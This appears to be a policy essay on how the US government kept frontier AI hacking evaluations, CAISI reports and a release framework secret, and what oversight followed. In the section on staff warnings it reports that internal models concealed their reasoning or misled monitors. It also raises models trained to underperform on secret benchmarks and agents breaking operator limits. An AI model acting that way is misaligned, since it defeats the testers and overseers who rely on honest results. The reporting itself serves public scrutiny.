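*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop, within 60 days, a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting several other officials.

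A company can ask the government whether the order covers a model it is developing. If it does, the company can let officials test the model for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" gets it. The company and the government choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. The order doesn't require a public release or set a date for one.

All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model.

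The order's confidential channel covers only hacking. Companies that discover a dangerous biological capability get no new place to report it, so Rebecca Hersman's complaint about the missing channel for biology still applies. The order also does not require anyone to tell the public or Congress what the tests find. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

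Defenders may get more from the rest of the order. It directed CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The clearinghouse resembles the office proposed in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, except that it handles individual flaws instead of findings about models. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury hadn't specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request.

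### Restrictions imposed in private

By 25 June the government had gone well beyond a voluntary review. Gold reports that an export-control order from the Commerce Department had led Anthropic to pull its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The White House had then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer" and that OpenAI did not want this arrangement in the long term.

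The best evidence that private action can be quick is that, just over three weeks after Trump signed the order, two leading companies had withdrawn or restricted their strongest models. Anthropic's announcement in April had not by itself led to anything as forceful.

The public knows about the request to OpenAI only through leaks. A source described it to CNN, and The Information, a technology news site, reported what Altman's memo said. Neither account gave outsiders enough information to judge whether GPT-5.6 was dangerous enough to justify the limits. CNN's source said OpenAI and the administration considered it "on par" with Mythos, but gave no test result to support the comparison.

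The episode also makes the ban on licensing look weak. The ban limits only what one section of the order authorises, so it doesn't stop the Commerce Department from using export law. A company that has just seen a competitor withdraw its best models also may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety, told CNN that the government should be able to recall dangerous models but called its approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

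### The halt to CAISI's reports

Before June, the US government also published its own findings through CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department that tests models before release. About a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models for the government.

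The Journal's sources disagreed about the motive for the halt. Some officials saw it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House replied that the whole administration was working closely together, but didn't explain why the reports had to stop. OpenAI had urged officials to preserve CAISI's powers and give it more resources, although the silence spared developers bad publicity.

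If the halt was meant to last only until the order was in effect, it might have ended in August, when the 60-day deadline passed. Members of Congress started asking about the halt that month. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had still not resumed publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

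Critics told the AP that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The critics' fear is almost impossible to test from outside, because outsiders can't see findings that are never published.

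Some information may still be reaching the public. NIST's estimate of how far the Chinese model GLM-5.3 trailed American models became public after the halt, and CAISSI helped write public guidance in October.

Britain's AISI still publishes results, but the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from it until US agencies have tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic didn't give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only some US organisations could use it.

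AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The loss is therefore partial, but for Mythos 5.1 the public had no AISI result to compare with Anthropic's own account, and the American centre that might have supplied a comparison had stopped publishing.

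### A lawsuit over seven pages

Agencies finished the order's voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't publish it, although only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which were themselves under review, had reviewed a draft that the public hadn't seen.

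Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's argument that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers can use them, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts. The government could reply that taking part is voluntary, but that is less convincing after what happened to GPT-5.6.

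| Date in 2026 | What the government did | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Announced that the framework was finished | The tests and thresholds are classified, and three companies saw a draft |
| By 15 September | Released 132 pages, nearly all redacted | Two senior technology officials took part in the discussions |
| 30 October | Refused to release any of 30 further records | The framework's title, date and length, and the existence of 28 messages about approved partners |

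The 132 pages came from the White House science office and were mostly blank, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful people invite corruption, as well as mistakes that openness could have prevented. She expected to agree soon with the administration on a timetable for releasing more documents. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

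The refusal was more informative than the 132 pages, because the government listed and described each record it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. In the 28 messages, sent between 25 June and 17 September, officials told AI companies which partners could use a covered model before its release. So officials were approving partners at least five weeks before they finished the framework, which fits Altman's description of access "customer by customer".

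The grounds for the refusal are a little puzzling. The White House had defended its decision not to publish by saying that being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*), but in October the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information. Parts of it may always have been classified, or officials may have classified it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

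The lawsuit hasn't made the framework public, but it has at least made it much clearer what is being withheld, because the two sides now have a list of specific documents to argue over.

### What can be said for the secrecy

The administration argues that national security tests may contain classified information. This is a convincing reason to keep the benchmark secret. A company that knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and a foreign government would learn which hacking skills most worry the NSA.

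There is also a good case for keeping the trusted partners' names secret. The government says it is withholding them because they come from confidential customer lists. Publishing them would also show attackers which organisations to break into to get an unreleased model, and a group of hobbyists has already gained access to Mythos Preview through a supplier.

Secret tests may also be better. A former official told CyberScoop that in earlier evaluations the government had relied on a lot of "hand holding" from the companies, which explained what they expected a model to do. By May 2026 officials felt ready to examine a model themselves. If they were, an NSA assessment could be stronger evidence than a developer's own system card, though few people could use it.

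None of this justifies keeping the whole framework secret. An attacker would gain little from knowing which agency is in charge, what companies agree to when they take part, or what legal authority the government relies on. The White House published the rules of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2017 while keeping individual software flaws secret, and it could do the same here.

Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether the review works. The Congressional Research Service thinks early review could help agencies find ways a model could be misused before it is released. It also warns that the review could miss important models if major developers decline to take part or officials define "covered" too narrowly, and that the time allowed might be too short. Outsiders can't tell whether any of this has happened. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about many models may also become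 a target for spies.

### An outside check on the NSA

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes a way to check the classified tests without publishing them. Her main objection is that the NSA Director can both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. If the NSA set the threshold too high, for example, a dangerous model could go on sale without the extra review, and outsiders could not know that it had come close to the threshold. She also objects that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

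Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. The centres have secure facilities and experience of both AI and cybersecurity, and they don't take money from the developers whose models they would judge. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. Adding an assessor would take time and money, but Liu thinks this is manageable because the centres already work under government contracts.

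This would be better than having the NSA check its own work. A regional bank that didn't get early access could look up the criteria and argue that it met them. But the research centres depend on money from federal agencies, including the department that the NSA belongs to, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The proposal also doesn't require anyone to publish the results, so voters would know that a second group of experts had looked at a model, but not how dangerous it was.

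### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

OpenAI learned in August 2026 of a breach of the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, and the public heard about it later. The delay in telling the government was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Even 10 days is longer than New York's new law will allow for critical safety incidents, and 40 days would exceed California's usual limit, though neither state wrote its rule with foreign governments in mind.

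The breach was more like an ordinary software flaw than a test result, because there was a particular system to secure. A short public silence while officials secure it is easy to defend, so telling the government before the public was justified. But a long wait before telling the government was not, because officials can't protect a portal if they don't know there is a problem. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out what had happened.

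American agencies now recommend more openness about incidents. On 16 October CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test advanced AI agents. The practices cover cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies ask operators to report such incidents and near misses to CAISSI and an NSA centre, and to share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible".

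The advice is striking because CAISSI has stopped publishing its own research. The two don't strictly conflict, since the practices cover incidents and CAISSI's missing reports were about how models performed in tests. But an incident is often the first proof that a model can do something dangerous, so a company that followed the advice would sometimes announce a capability that CAISSI would keep quiet about. The words "where appropriate" also let companies delay considerably. A Senate bill under consideration would set a firmer rule, requiring the Pentagon's big AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

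### Staff warnings about unreleased models

Findings can also reach the public through employees. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises the Axios story. In tests, some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought new training should stop.

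These warnings are mostly about losing control of a model, not about criminals misusing one. They still matter for findings about misuse, because a model that misleads its testers could also hide a dangerous capability from them.

Politicians reacted quickly. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the next year. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

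The story has received a lot of attention for one that outsiders can hardly check. The employees were anonymous, and neither company published test results that would confirm or refute what they said. A model still in internal use may have no public system card. The public also can't see the risk summaries that California receives in confidence, which might show whether the employees were right.

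The case also shows a limit of keeping findings inside a company. Anthropic and OpenAI had not announced what these employees described, but the public heard about it anyway, in a more alarming and less precise form than a published test report would have provided.

### What Congress has done so far

Public findings sometimes reach people with the power to demand answers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report on chatbots led to the promise of a Senate hearing, where senators could ask, in a closed session if necessary, which chatbot produced which harmful plan. GAO had an advantage over CAISI because it works for Congress and doesn't need the White House's permission to publish.

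Congress is also about to change hands. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two subjects, so it can't show how many of these voters were thinking about dangerous capabilities and how many about data centre construction near their homes.

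Democrats and outside groups have said that their oversight plans cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety and innovation, with more than two dozen members, intends to work out what went wrong when AI systems malfunction and inform Congress's response. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Politico reported that the new version would expand safety incident reporting, require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, and override state laws only where they are weaker.

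By 1 December these were still plans. The party may not agree on who should carry them out, since some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction. But from January the new majority could subpoena the seven-page framework and read it in private, which would let a body outside the executive branch question it without making it public. Members of Congress know what to ask for because the White House announced that the framework existed and Protect Democracy forced the government to describe it.

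### Successes that leave no trace

The public record makes confidential channels look less effective than they are. If a company quietly warns an agency, the agency gets a few software makers to fix their products, and no attack happens, journalists have nothing to report. But the story usually gets out when a warning arrives too late and somebody breaks into a government website.

Suppose agencies receive 20 confidential warnings in a year and handle 16 of them well. If outsiders hear about one of the 16 successes and two of the four failures, two thirds of the cases they know about are failures, although the true failure rate is 20%.

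The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because officials can leak their successes and classify their mistakes. If an agency ignores a warning and by luck no attack follows, outsiders don't hear about that failure either. So the lack of known successes or disasters under Executive Order 14409 is only weak evidence about whether the order works.

The date of the Mythos announcement, in April 2026, is publicly known, so it is easy to credit the announcement with whatever happened next, including things that officials were already planning. No one can observe what would have happened if the same model had existed but had not been announced.

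Recording how many warnings each agency received, how long it took to act and what it did would remove some of the bias against confidential channels. Agencies could publish the totals after a year's delay, without naming a model or a company. The order doesn't require anyone to keep these records.
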